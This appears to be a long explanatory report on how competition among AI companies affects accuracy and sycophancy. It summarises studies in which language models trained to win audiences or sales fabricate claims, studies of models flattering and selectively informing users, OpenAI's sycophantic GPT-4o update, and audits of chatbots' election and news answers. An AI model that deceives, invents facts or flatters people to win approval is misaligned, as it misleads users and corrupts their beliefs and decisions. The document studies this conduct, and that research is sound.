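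Companies must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge with two AI advisers, one for the prosecution and one for the defence. Of every 300 defendants, 200 are guilty. Each adviser's designer assumes that the judge has no other source of information. The prosecution's model reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict them all. The defence's model reports that all 100 innocent defendants are innocent, but says the same of 100 guilty ones. The judge acquits when the odds are even, so all 200 go free. That makes 100 wrong verdicts, as many as if the judge had convicted everyone. If the designers had taken each other into account, the judge would have learned the truth in every case.

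Competition does not better protect someone who uses a single AI model without comparing it with others, because the model's maker faces no pressure from rivals.

To test how easily AI models might satisfy the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its scores as a person's values. They then reworded the instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect copies. The best weighted combination of the copies had about half the error of the best single copy. When the target was people's average film ratings instead, combining copies cut the error by about three-quarters. They also simulated small markets with up to six AI advisers, in which the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Adding a second adviser usually improved the user's results substantially.

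Random errors around a shared target tend to cancel out, so the tests with reworded instructions are weak evidence about whether companies' commercial interests would also cancel out. The theory also assumes that users know how every model behaves and draw the right conclusions from its output. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), extends the theory to many users with different goals.

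The model's most important assumption for news is that users care only about the facts and the choice they make, not about having their beliefs confirmed. If users enjoy being agreed with for its own sake, an AI system that shared their goals perfectly would sometimes flatter them.

### Giving up accuracy to win users

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, model companies that make predictions for people and compete to win them as users. Each person goes to a provider that is right about them, choosing at random if several are. A provider's accuracy is the share of all people it gets right. When there are two providers, each one's market share is:

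½ × (its accuracy + the share of people that only it gets right)

A provider gains a whole user when it alone is right about a person, but only half a user when its rival is right too. This gives it a reason to be right where its rival is wrong, even if that means making more mistakes overall.

Suppose two weather services compete for 100 people, 50 on the coast and 50 inland. A general forecast is right for 35 people in each place. A coastal forecast is right for all 50 people on the coast but only 10 inland, and an inland forecast does the reverse. In each case, the general forecast is also right for those 10 people.

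| | Both general | One coastal, one general | One coastal, one inland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first service | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the second service | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Users of the first service | 35 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Users of the second service | 35 | 47.5 | 50 |
| People with a correct forecast available | 70 | 85 | 100 |

The first service loses 10 points of accuracy by specialising in the coast but gains users. Its rival gains even more users without changing anything, because the two now overlap less. The rival then gains again by specialising in inland forecasts. Neither can do better by switching back. Both services are now less accurate, but everyone can get a correct forecast.

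People benefit only if they find the service that suits them. If they picked one at random and stayed with it, about 60 of them would get a correct forecast, down from 70. Specialisation therefore helps people who compare services and hurts those who don't, much as opposed slants do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

Einav and Rosenfeld also ran simulations on real data about criminal defendants and people's incomes. When two providers competed, the number of people whom at least one of them got right rose by 17 to 52 per cent, depending on the data. With six providers, it rose by 23 to 64 per cent. In one simulation with three providers, the one with the largest market share (36 per cent) was wrong about more than half of all people. It led the market because, for 28.5 per cent of people, it was the only provider that was right.

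Better data did not always help users. In one test with two providers, every user had a provider that predicted correctly for them when the providers used only two facts about each person. When the providers used all the available facts, 84 per cent of users did. Each provider could predict more accurately with the extra facts, but this left fewer people for a rival to specialise in.

The model assumes that people find out which providers are right about them. Einav and Rosenfeld suggest that this assumption could also stand for slower processes, such as providers building a reputation, but those need feedback, which news readers often lack. If people instead treat an answer as right when it matches their politics, then under the same formula one provider gains by pleasing the left and another by pleasing the right, and the model would count both groups as well served.

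### Language models trained to win an audience

In *A Market for Accuracy*, a provider loses a user when its prediction for that user is wrong. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience that could not check what it read. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

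A model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people who chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments on both versions.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for misleading messages. These were messages with deceptive claims in the sales task, and messages with figures that were not in the source in the other two tasks. The table gives the results for text feedback.

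| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

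Misleading messages became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. Rejection fine-tuning increased success slightly less and produced a similar pattern of deception. Both methods also led to more populist language in the campaign speeches. In one social media example, an article on a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

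El and Zou report that Qwen's misleading posts rose by 188.6 per cent, or about three more in every hundred posts. Its misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. Deception explains little of the models' success in selling. If all of Llama's misleading pitches had won, they would have added about 1.3 percentage points to its win rate, but the actual gain was 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, most of the improvement must have come from style or other changes.

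The simulated audience was also peculiar, made up of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models still won more contests. Deceptive sales claims and populist language still increased, but the frequency of unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not change on average. In social media posts, unsupported figures became less common in three of four cases.

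When real people made 925 choices between sales pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama, they preferred the trained version's 56.2 per cent of the time, close to its win rate in the simulation. This test did not show whether they would have noticed or minded the false claims. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce it.

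The experiment also did not vary the number of competitors. During training, each draft competed only against another draft from the same model, as a monopolist might test two advertisements. El and Zou therefore measured the effect of training for approval, which can happen without competition, though competition may encourage it.

Both models have eight billion parameters each, far fewer than the models behind the leading AI assistants. Larger models can also lie to win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested AI agents that bid against one another, including one based on GPT-5, and found that they deceived by default. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, the agents lied more but did not win more often.

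### Making lies cost sales

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, used larger models, without extra training, as merchants in a simulated online market. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each merchant saw some of its product's real features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Yang and colleagues counted a feature as fabricated if the merchant added it and the product's full record did not support it.

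The researchers tried six ways of telling the merchants to be honest, from a polite request to a strict ban. When the instructions also pressed the merchants to win, 43 to 93 per cent of the features they added were fabricated, compared with 82 to 99 per cent when nothing was said about honesty. Only a warning that false claims would damage the merchant's reputation made much difference, and only for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini.

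These instructions told merchants to list only genuine features, but also that their only objective was to beat competitors, so the experiment partly measures which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. A business could easily give its sales agent a similar mix of instructions, though.

Yang and colleagues also varied how directly the merchants competed. Fabrication was negligible when merchants sold different products, but rose sharply when many sold the same ones. Merchants whose products have the same real features can stand out only by inventing extra ones. Buyers played by language models chose a listing with one invented feature over an honest listing at least 80 per cent of the time.

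Platforms usually can't check every claim, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that relies on customers' complaints. In their simulation, about 5 per cent of satisfied customers complain by mistake. A seller's loss of reputation in each round is:

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

Here D is the share of customers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the severity of the penalty. A seller loses no reputation if D is below 7.5 per cent, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The penalty increases with reputation because buyers check trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. If c is 1 and 17.5 per cent of customers complain, a seller with a perfect rating loses 0.46, or 2.3 stars out of five, and a seller with a middling rating loses 1.4 stars.

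Honest sellers kept all their sales under this system but lost 9 per cent of them under a flat penalty without the 7.5 per cent allowance. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers, so fewer buyers were misled. But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They fabricated much less only when, after their rating fell, they received a note saying that their last change had hurt sales and that they should reverse it. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general note about reviewing their work had no effect.

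Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But the note also told the merchants what to do, and no group received it without a real fall in reputation, so they may have changed partly because they were following instructions.

A penalty of this kind would be harder to apply to news. A buyer will probably notice that a "waterproof" watch has stopped working, but someone who reads that 80 people died in Quetta is unlikely to find out that the source article said 78. Readers may also complain about accurate answers they dislike, so a penalty based on complaints could encourage sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

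### What it takes to be chosen

Some of the disagreement between these papers comes from their methods. Collina and colleagues, like Einav and Rosenfeld, work out where competition leads once companies have adjusted to one another. The simulations show how particular language models behaved after brief training or a few rounds of trade. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, merchants kept lying after the lies had begun to reduce their sales. A company with good accounts might not do that for long.

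The agents in the two simulations also couldn't expose each other. A merchant could copy or outdo a rival's false claim, but couldn't tell buyers it was false. In Collina and colleagues' model, by contrast, a user can show one AI model's answer to another and ask for criticism.

The papers also differ in what they assume the competitors want. The drug companies in the doctor example care about patients as well as sales. If they cared only about sales, the average of their goals would not reflect which drug works best, and the guarantee would no longer hold. El and Zou's models and Yang and colleagues' merchants had no such stake in the buyer's welfare. Neither did Einav and Rosenfeld's providers, but users in that model went only to a provider that was right about them. Likewise, an AI company that depends on subscriptions profits from accurate answers only to the extent that accuracy makes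 people choose its assistant.

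## Experiments on whether users prefer AI that agrees with them

If users like an AI assistant to agree with them, a company can win customers from its rivals by making its assistant more sycophantic, even if the answers become less accurate. An assistant can also slant its answers to suit each user, telling a policy's supporters about its benefits and its opponents about its drawbacks, whereas a newspaper prints one slant for all its readers.

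### How much assistants agree with their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the replies of 11 language models with those of people. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues took some of their test messages from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder reports that the top-voted human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47 per cent of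 a set of harmful actions, which included faking a supervisor's signature.

These percentages can mislead. A forum's majority may misjudge a quarrel because it hears only one side. Cheng and colleagues also left out replies that took no clear side. When people simply asked for advice, the typical model took a clear side in only 885 of 3,027 replies.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, counted the arguments models gave instead of their verdicts. They wrote 60 messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning, and sent them to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the two in their main experiment. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but the increase could easily be chance. All the models date from before mid-May 2026, so newer ones may differ.

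Competition among these companies has therefore not eliminated sycophancy. It is unclear whether competition has made sycophancy worse, because the comparison can't show how sycophantic the models would be with fewer companies competing.

### Which assistant people would use again

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

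People rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and trusted it more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again about 13 per cent higher, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Some may therefore have taken its agreement as a sign that it was reliable, as readers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, instead of simply enjoying being agreed with.

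Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want a chatbot to agree with them more than an ordinary one does. Their 1,500 participants discussed some decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with a more sycophantic one, which had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be chance. By comparison, they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

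The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different changes. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, one chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a roughly normal amount of agreement with a larger one. Together, the results suggest that people prefer the amount of agreement they already get to much less or much more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount users like most.

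In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspaper readers prefer reporting that falls partway between the facts and their own beliefs. If AI users have similar preferences, competing companies will all settle on a moderate amount of sycophancy, and none will gain by offering more or less.

Neither study tested an assistant that agrees with users only slightly less, such as a polite one that gives equal numbers of arguments for and against. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. It is therefore unclear whether a company would lose users by making its assistant more balanced.

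### What agreement does to beliefs and decisions

People who discussed their own quarrels with the agreeable chatbot afterwards rated how right they had been at about 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among those who talked to the critical one. They were also less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person, half of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical ones. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. This made people trust the reply more but did not change its effect on their judgment.

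But every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the experiment can't show whether the agreeable chatbot made people more self-righteous or the critical one made them doubt themselves. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any advice, the agreeable chatbot had no effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions made without AI. Each participant was given ten of thirty tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money or working out someone's tax bill. People first said which way they leaned, for instance towards giving a lot or a little. They then decided either straight away or after talking to one of the two chatbots for about three minutes. The table shows the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings.

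| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

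An unbalanced answer can still include something the user has missed. When one participant was leaning towards taking on more paid counting jobs, the ordinary chatbot replied that more jobs would bring in more money, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. Someone who already wants the money learns little from being told about it, but may not have considered how long the work would feel.

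The more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer such warnings, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as they did without a chatbot. It also seemed to reduce errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, while making people more certain of their answers. Sycophancy therefore did harm, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed the harm from its own sycophancy.

Most researchers had not expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 per cent predicted that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart. Only six of the experts predicted both that it would bring the groups together and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

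Few of the tasks involved participants' pride or identity the way a quarrel with a friend does. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects that do, which could include partisan news. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which ordinary assistants did not change people's attitudes but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

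### When an assistant picks evidence to fit the user's guess

The ordinary chatbot in these tasks still raised some opposing arguments. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies what happens when a user sees hardly any contrary evidence.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out a rule that governed sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even. Many people first guess a narrower rule in such tasks, for example that each number is two more than the last. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, then received another set of numbers. If the chatbot gives 8-10-12 to someone who guessed the narrower rule, the numbers fit both that guess and the real rule, so the person can't discover the mistake from them.

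| Numbers the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (on a scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets that followed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Flattery alone was probably not the cause. When Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but let it choose the numbers, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule. However, each group had only about a hundred people, and those who saw random numbers were more likely to stop before giving a final confidence rating.

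People can be misled in this way even if they reason well and have no wish to be right. Suppose someone thinks the rules "rising by two" and "all even" are equally likely, and the chatbot could show 10 sets that fit the first rule or 100 that fit the second. If it picks at random from the sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 has a one-in-ten chance of appearing under the first rule and a one-in-a-hundred chance under the second. Seeing it therefore makes "rising by two" ten times as likely as "all even". But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because the person had guessed "rising by two", it would have appeared under either rule, and the person should still consider the two rules equally likely.

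In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated the effect of sycophancy over a long conversation. Their simulated user starts out undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot finds two new facts and mentions one. Suppose vaccines are safe and each fact has a 60 per cent chance of supporting that. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random, so it mentions a misleading fact 40 per cent of the time.

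A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can do more damage. If the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot mentions a misleading fact whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The user then becomes more doubtful and more likely to express doubt in the next round, so the chatbot again looks for facts that support that doubt.

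Chandra and colleagues counted how many simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of a false answer. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Fewer were misled when the chatbot could use only true facts, or when users knew that it might be sycophantic. Some users were still misled when both measures were combined. Users who knew about the possible sycophancy were misled more often by selected truths than by invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

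The simulated users had no source besides the AI assistant for all 100 rounds. A newspaper would have helped them, because its choice of facts does not depend on what one reader has just said. A second assistant may help less. If a user expresses the same opinion to both assistants, each may select evidence that supports it, as all the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison tended to do. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the opinion is correct, much like agreement between two newspapers that reprinted the same wire story. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments gave people two assistants to compare on the same question.

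### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outside the laboratory, OpenAI has described how users' ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

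OpenAI then tried several versions on small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that users preferred the responses of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people too much. But OpenAI did not yet test models for sycophancy before release, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI relied on the usage figures and finished releasing HH on 25 April 2025.

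Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This fault was easy to spot because people could see that a soggy cereal café is a bad idea without checking any facts. Milder sycophancy drew less protest. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates were. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

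In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and many users protested that it was cold. Altman announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after the company had said it would retire the model, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

That October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Competition was therefore pushing the company to make its assistant more appealing, though the memo does not show that this pressure made the answers less accurate.

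The way OpenAI measures success could also encourage sycophancy. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. But it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

A company may be able to make its AI warm without having it agree with users as much. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies came in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no clear effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right, whereas endorsement had a large effect. OpenAI (2026) said the users who wanted GPT-4o back had preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and it gave users of its newer models controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

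By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February. Some of its remaining fans tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). The 0.1 per cent figure may understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users, who had to choose it over the default.

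## Tests of how accurately rival chatbots answer questions about the news

In Einav and Rosenfeld's model, users go to whichever AI provider is right about them. Real users can do this only if AI assistants differ in accuracy and people can find out which is best. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested rival chatbots on news and voting. They found large differences but disagreed about which chatbot was most accurate.

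### Questions about voting

Voting rules suit this kind of test because answers can be checked against official sources and a mistake can stop someone from voting. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products, using questions that people often type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in October. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9 per cent of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

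Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four must have done so in about 7 per cent of answers on average, so at least one of them probably did better than ChatGPT.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR. A developer interface lets other software send questions to a model without the instructions that a company adds in its own app. Anthropic had recently changed those instructions to improve Claude's replies to requests for voting advice. The nonprofit replied that it had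 compared Claude's responses through the interface with those on the web and found them similar.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI complained of an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", apparently referring to a separate test in which NPR pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates and four eventually did.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, five of them through developer interfaces, so the same dispute could arise over their results. They asked 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, and seven analysts compared the replies with answers from official sources. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 per cent. The other four scored between 61 and 66 per cent, including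 Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64. GPT-5.5 and Claude were both tested through developer interfaces, so the interface explains the gap between them only if Claude's app prevents more errors than ChatGPT's.

Across all six models, 71 per cent of the English answers were accurate and complete. More than half of the rest were correct but left out something a voter needed. In Spanish, 55 per cent of the answers were accurate and complete.

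Chatbots did worse on a harder task in a *Washington Post* test, which asked six of them to list the races and candidates for an address in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). They failed to name the address's congressional district 48 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT gave one Missouri voter a Senate race that did not exist.

### Propaganda and false premises

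People also ask chatbots about things that never happened. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave NPR 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots by hand.

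The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They did better than ordinary search engines. For this comparison, NPR judged that an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and that a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. But the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered.

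A chatbot can repeat a falsehood and still include a warning. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunking the story.

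Google said that questions like these were rare and did not represent normal use, but it had updated some of the answers. Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Public tests can therefore expose errors and embarrass a company into correcting them, as a rival newspaper can. But a company may correct its answers to the tested questions without fixing its answers to similar ones.

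Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims even after the charity had written about them.

### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models on events the BBC had reported the same day. Over two weeks in February, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 per cent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 per cent and GPT-5 85.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash therefore made an error about once in 23 questions, and GPT-5 about once in seven.

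When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options on one day in April, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points on average, though the ranking stayed the same. Putting a small false detail in the question lowered accuracy more. Four models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on questions without false details dropped to between 19 per cent (GPT-5) and 70 per cent (Grok).

Most errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong article or none at all. The BBC tries to keep AI firms from collecting its articles, which may have put some companies at a disadvantage. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 hardly ever did. Grok's high score may therefore be partly due to its developer following the BBC's wishes less closely than other companies did.

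In May 2026 the evaluation firm Forum AI published almost the opposite ranking in *Introducing NewsBench*. It put 3,136 questions about politics, the economy and other subjects to four chatbots and had AI judges check the answers for factual errors. The firm had adjusted these judges until they agreed with a panel of human experts 86 per cent of the time. The judges found at least one error in 9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, 25 per cent of Gemini's, 41 per cent of Claude's and 43 per cent of Grok's.

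### Why the rankings disagree

Claude did best in an earlier NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots, in August 2025. According to Euronews (2025), it repeated false claims in 10 per cent of its answers, while ChatGPT did so in 40 per cent. The table compares that audit with the later tests.

| Test | What counted as a failure | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 (Euronews) | Repeating a false claim | 40% | 10% | 17% | – |
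| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Choosing a wrong option | 15% | 10% | 4% (Flash) | 5% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error | 9% | 41% | 25% | 43% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | An incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer | 11% | 36% | 16% | 34% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | A wrong or outdated fact about voting | about 10% | about 33% | – | – |

Someone choosing a chatbot based on the February test would have picked Gemini or Grok, but three months later ChatGPT came first and Grok last in Forum AI's results.

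The models changed between tests. The February test used GPT-5, and by June OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5. The last three tests used different questions and graders, but ChatGPT scored far higher than Claude in all of them. ChatGPT therefore probably had an advantage by the middle of 2026, at least on American voting rules.

Error rates also depend on what the testers count. Suppose two chatbots each have a 2 per cent chance of getting any given fact wrong. If one states five facts per answer, about 10 per cent of its answers will contain at least one error. If the other states twenty, about 33 per cent will. Forum AI's measure would make the second chatbot look three times worse, though each of its statements is just as reliable. A multiple-choice test would show no difference. For the same reason, these figures are not comparable with the error rate that Maier found in local newspapers.

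Small gaps between models' scores may be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model 150 ordinary questions in English, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini amounts to about eight answers. They asked each question only once, and a model may answer differently the next time. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can also depend on who is asking.

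To measure how much chatbots' answers change, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 70 answers to each question from each chatbot. Its staff graded the answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, and none that repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, so someone who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is typical.

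### Whether chatbots are improving

In March 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools tended to guess when they should have declined to answer, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT's search tool got 57 per cent of the articles completely wrong, and Perplexity, the best tool, was wrong about 37 per cent.

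The Next Web adds that these numbers "have not improved", and cites Forum AI's test as confirmation. But Forum AI looked for factual errors in answers, while the Tow Center asked chatbots to trace quotations to their sources. A chatbot could get much better at one task without improving at the other.

Whether chatbots appear to improve on a repeated test can depend on how refusals are counted. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The share of responses that debunked the claim therefore rose too, from 51 to 65 per cent. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) counted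 a refusal as a failure. By that rule, the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent over the year.

The rate of false answers fell to just over 28 per cent in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This does not prove that the chatbots improved, because the audit covered eleven chatbots instead of ten and used only ten false claims, which may have been easier or harder to debunk than earlier ones.

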